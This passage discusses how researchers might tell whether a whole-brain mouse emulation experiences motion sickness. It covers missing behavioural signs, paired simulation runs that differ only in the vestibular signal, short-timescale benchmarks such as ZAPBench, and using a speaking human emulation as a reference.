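A mouse emulation can't describe its symptoms, and some of the usual signs of nausea in mice could be missing even if it felt ill. Mice have to learn to avoid a flavour, so an emulation with fixed synapses would keep drinking the liquid however ill it had felt. Its body temperature could fall only if the simulated body produced heat, and it could lose its appetite only if that body got hungry. It would be more informative if the virtual mouse stopped moving its head, but it might only be unsteady.

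Researchers could record every simulated cell in an emulation at once, which they can't do in a living animal. They could also start two runs from the same saved state, with the same random noise, and change only the vestibular signal in one. Any difference between the runs would come from that signal. The sled experiment with electric currents could only approximate this comparison, because its volunteers came back on different days.

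The researchers could then check whether the difference reached cells that respond to nauseating drugs in living mice, and whether silencing those cells made the other signs disappear. They would have to look at individual cells rather than whole groups, and run the emulation long enough for motion sickness to develop, which usually takes minutes. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced tests of simulated brain activity, covers 30 seconds at a time in larval zebrafish, so a model could pass such a test and still be wrong about everything that builds up slowly.

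A human emulation with working speech could tell researchers when it felt sick. If the same cells fired whenever it reported nausea and stopped when it recovered, researchers could reasonably check those cells for signs of nausea in emulations that cannot speak. The corresponding cells in a mouse would be a less certain guide, because mice cannot vomit and their nausea circuits may differ from ours.
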